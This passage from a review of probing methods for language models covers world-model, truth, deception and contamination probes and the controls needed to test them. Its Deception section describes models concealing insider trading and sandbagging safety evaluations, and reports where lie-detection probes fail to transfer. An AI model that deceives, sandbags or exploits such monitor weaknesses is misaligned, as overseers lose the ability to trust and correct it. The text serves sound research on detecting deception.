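The strongest evidence comes from interventions. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's vectors, from the fourth layer upwards, until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions wrongly included or omitted an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues did about as well with a simpler method, adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the vectors (0.10 errors). They could also make the network predict moves as if a disc were absent (0.02 errors).

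This is more convincing than the erasure experiments on BERT, because damaging a vector can easily make predictions worse but would be very unlikely to make them match the legal moves for another specific board position.

The board only partly explains how the network plays. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the complete board. They suggest that shortcuts are enough when few squares remain empty. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the network as combining a world model with brittle heuristics. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites work that found the network's world model fragmented, and warns that probes can make such a model look sounder than it is. *Revisiting the Othello World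 Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the board experiment to larger networks, covering seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5.

### Truth

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true along a single direction, and that a probe fitted to one set of statements works on others. They used the mass-mean probe, which takes the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements. Li and Kim later applied this type of probe to grammaticality.

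Garg tested how well the wording of the statements alone predicts whether they are true by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words, without any language model. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these classifiers performed close to chance. On statements comparing two numbers, they were right 97% to 99% of the time. In true statements such as *Eighty is larger than sixty*, the first number tends to be high, so a classifier can learn most answers from that word alone. A high probe score on new statements from the same set is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

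It is better to test probes on a different kind of statement from the ones they were trained on. The table compares the scores Marks and Tegmark published for their probes with those of Garg's text classifiers, which were trained on the same statements.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text classifier (%) | Probe, Llama-2-13B (%) | Probe, Llama-2-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
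| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the last row, the text classifier is wrong every time because it treats a high first number as a sign of truth, but a high first number makes a "smaller than" statement false. The probe on the 13-billion-weight model does almost as badly, so it had apparently learned to use the sizes of the numbers too. Training on both kinds of comparison removes this cue, because the same number predicts opposite answers in the two sets. The probe must then use something else that the true statements share, and this also works on translations.

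The first two rows are good evidence that these models contain a linear signal close to truth, because number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share no wording, and an untrained network would not contain the vocabulary. The last two rows show that a probe fitted to one kind of statement can easily miss this signal. Using a larger model does not always prevent this, since a probe on the 70-billion-weight model did worse than guessing on negated city locations.

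Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure in an earlier truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell, which misclassified negated versions of statements from its own training data (recounted in Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). A truth probe should classify *Paris is in France* as true and *Paris is not in France* as false. A probe that gives both the same label may be responding to something they share, such as a familiar pairing of city and country.

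Barez and colleagues list Marks and Tegmark among the researchers who have checked a probe's direction by intervening on the network. Such a check can show that the direction affects the network's output, but not that it will still track truth in untested kinds of statements.

### Deception

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so a probe for lies should detect intent to deceive rather than falsehood. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build such a probe in 2025. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that logistic regression, a linear classifier, did best among the several probes they compared on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

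In each pair of training examples, the model's reply is the same factual statement, but one example begins with an instruction to pretend to be honest and the other with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe is trained to identify the instruction from the reply's vectors. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes *The blue whale is the* but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

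Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on situations very different from this training data, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC on such datasets was above 0.96. This was an impressive result because transferring from simple facts to strategic deception is a much harder test than classifying held-out facts.

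Later tests on smaller models gave weaker results. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten deception datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a set with explicit instructions to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On a set where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned, the score was 0.374, so the probe more often than not rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a dishonest one. These results show that the method cannot be assumed to work on a new model, but they do not refute the original results, because both the model and its replies were different.

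When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained and tested a probe on separate parts of each dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Someone who ran only this ordinary test would conclude that deception is easy to detect.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with varying instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. They infer that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than content. The result fits that view, but the instructions also define the training labels, so a probe could respond to other effects of being told to pretend. Parrack and colleagues found in 2025 that such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

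Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception an organisation is worried about. Choosing the best of their probes separately for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. The 0.797 figure overstates what a user could achieve, because they chose the probes after seeing the test results. The best single probe they could choose in advance averaged 0.721.

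A perfect score can be suspicious too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.000. According to the paper, the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template, which was the same for all three subjects.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why deception probes fail to transfer. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset. Probes trained directly on those datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The model's activations therefore contained information that separates honest from deceptive replies in all three datasets, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction for them.

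Yoo and Skapars then limited the probe to between 8 and 15 of the directions along which the role-play vectors vary most, using labelled examples from the test domain to choose them. The probe was still trained only on role-play, but it nearly matched probes trained on the test datasets. They also tried choosing directions without these labels, by asking a language model which ones seemed general. This raised the score to 0.881 on the first insider-trading set, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. No one can yet reliably find the better directions without labelled test-domain examples.

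### What the text alone gives away

Garg's text classifiers also cast doubt on other well-known claims. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat's vectors, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg's classifiers, given only the words of the conversations, reached 92% to 98%. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the words often revealed the attributes. The probes may still detect an internal representation of the user, but these accuracies are not evidence of one.

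Linear probes in a study by Gurnee and Tegmark support the claim that Llama-2-70B has a rough map of the world, but not that it has a map of New York City. The probes accounted for 91% of the variance in world coordinates, compared with 61% for a classifier that saw only the spelling of the place names. For places within New York City, the figures were 36% and 33%, a difference within the margin of error. Names there often include a borough or a number, so spelling alone can indicate location.

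The same control matters for benchmark contamination, where test questions in a model's training data inflate its scores. Some researchers look for contamination with a probe trained to separate texts that were in the training data from texts that were not. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires comparing the probe with a classifier that uses none of the model's own computation. This classifier's inputs are an average of the context-free word vectors, short sequences of characters, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and probabilities from another language model that was not trained on the texts.

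Braun's text classifier was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA, a popular dataset for testing whether a model saw a text in training. The seen and unseen texts come from different periods, so they differ in topic and vocabulary, and no probe score on this dataset is evidence of memorisation. On two better-matched pairs of datasets, the classifier scored between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

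However, subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's is an unreliable correction. In simulations with nothing to detect, Braun found that this method raised a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 text features and 99% with 1,200. The larger set made the text classifier less accurate, so the probe seemed better by comparison. The information-theoretic estimates of 2020, which subtracted one probe's result from another's, had a similar weakness.

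### Random networks and null tests

Researchers have also applied the untrained-network baseline to newer methods. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then look for a readable description of each feature. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders score similarly on random and trained transformers. The early probing studies make this less surprising, since random layers preserve word identity and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Readable features are therefore not by themselves evidence of what a model has learned.

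The "dead salmon" argument extends this concern to statistics. It is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, because they had not corrected for the many comparisons they made. The argument is that interpretability researchers should first check how often their method gives an equally good result when there is nothing to find, for instance with random weights or shuffled labels.

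Braun's tests on real models illustrate how delicate such a check can be. One test used a model with 1.4 billion weights. Other researchers had inserted a random part of a benchmark into its training data, repeating each question 7 or 50 times. The random selection makes the inserted and omitted questions comparable, and the text classifier could not tell them apart. Braun compared the probe's accuracy across layers with a baseline and with the results for shuffled labels.

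One of four tests was significant (p = 0.0075). That test used 7 copies, although 50 copies should leave a clearer trace. The baseline was an estimate from a random split of the data, and it varied more between splits than the shuffled results did. When Braun included this uncertainty, p rose to 0.0745 and no test was significant. The probe may have been too weak to detect a real trace, so these results do not rule one out.

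### A control task for reasoning

Language models often answer better when they write out their reasoning first. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, published in November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas tested which of the vectors computed during this reasoning help a model reach the answer. They ran each question twice, once with reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They copied the vector of one reasoning token into the last position of the second prompt and let the model answer. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" otherwise.

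On average over 25 tasks, 17% of the vectors they tested were recovering in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For each task, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from the vector and tested it on held-out questions. The average AUROC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

Position is an obvious shortcut here. Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe that reads only how far along a token is will beat guessing. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls against this:

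- In the origin control, every vector at the same position gets the same random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of word types.
- In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among the vectors at each position. If 30 out of 100 vectors at the tenth token are recovering, 30 still have that label afterwards, but which 30 is random.

A probe that uses only position should be equally accurate on the real labels and the within-position control labels, so its selectivity on that control would be about zero.

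| AUROC, average over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position scores are close to 0.5, so position explains little of the probes' success. Selectivity on this control was positive for every task in both models, but only 0.042 on Qwen's weakest task. The probes also transferred partly to other tasks, averaging an AUROC of 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen, while the within-position control probes stayed near 0.5.

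The controls suit the shortcut they were designed to test, but they do not exclude others. Shuffling the labels at a position also separates each label from its question, so a probe that only detected easy questions would pass. Neither control tests whether the probe detects the word at that position, which the original control tasks were designed to test.

The probes worked across questions, but this did not lead to a general way of improving answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction from each question's own recovering and failed vectors and turned the model's vector towards it. In LLaMA, this raised average accuracy with the answer-only instruction from 46% to 85%. The model still wrote out short steps where a task needed calculation, but it generated only about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 when asked to reason. However, building such a direction requires knowing the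 right answer, and averaging the directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%.

### Current reporting standards

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask researchers who publish probing results to:

1. report a control-task baseline;
2. use the simplest probe that will do, unless they can justify a more complex one;
3. test whether the network uses the property, by erasing it or by swapping activations between inputs;
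4. show the trend across layers and not only the best score;
5. keep claims about encoding separate from claims about use;
6. check that the findings hold across random seeds and data splits.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which isn't precise enough. If each input has its own random label, selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The labels have to depend on something that recurs in the test data, such as the word type or the position.

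The list also omits the two checks that made the most difference for truth, deception and user attributes: comparison with a classifier that sees only the text, and testing on other datasets. New splits of the same data would not have exposed the weakness of the deception probes that scored 0.993 on their own dataset. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random representations, but only elsewhere in the survey.

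They consider probe-based detectors suitable for early warning and for auditing a model for sensitive information, but not for judging whether a model is safe or aligned. The deception results support this distinction. An alarm from a probe can be a good reason to examine a conversation more closely, but the absence of an alarm is little reassurance when the same detector scores 0.984 on one kind of lie and 0.374 on another.
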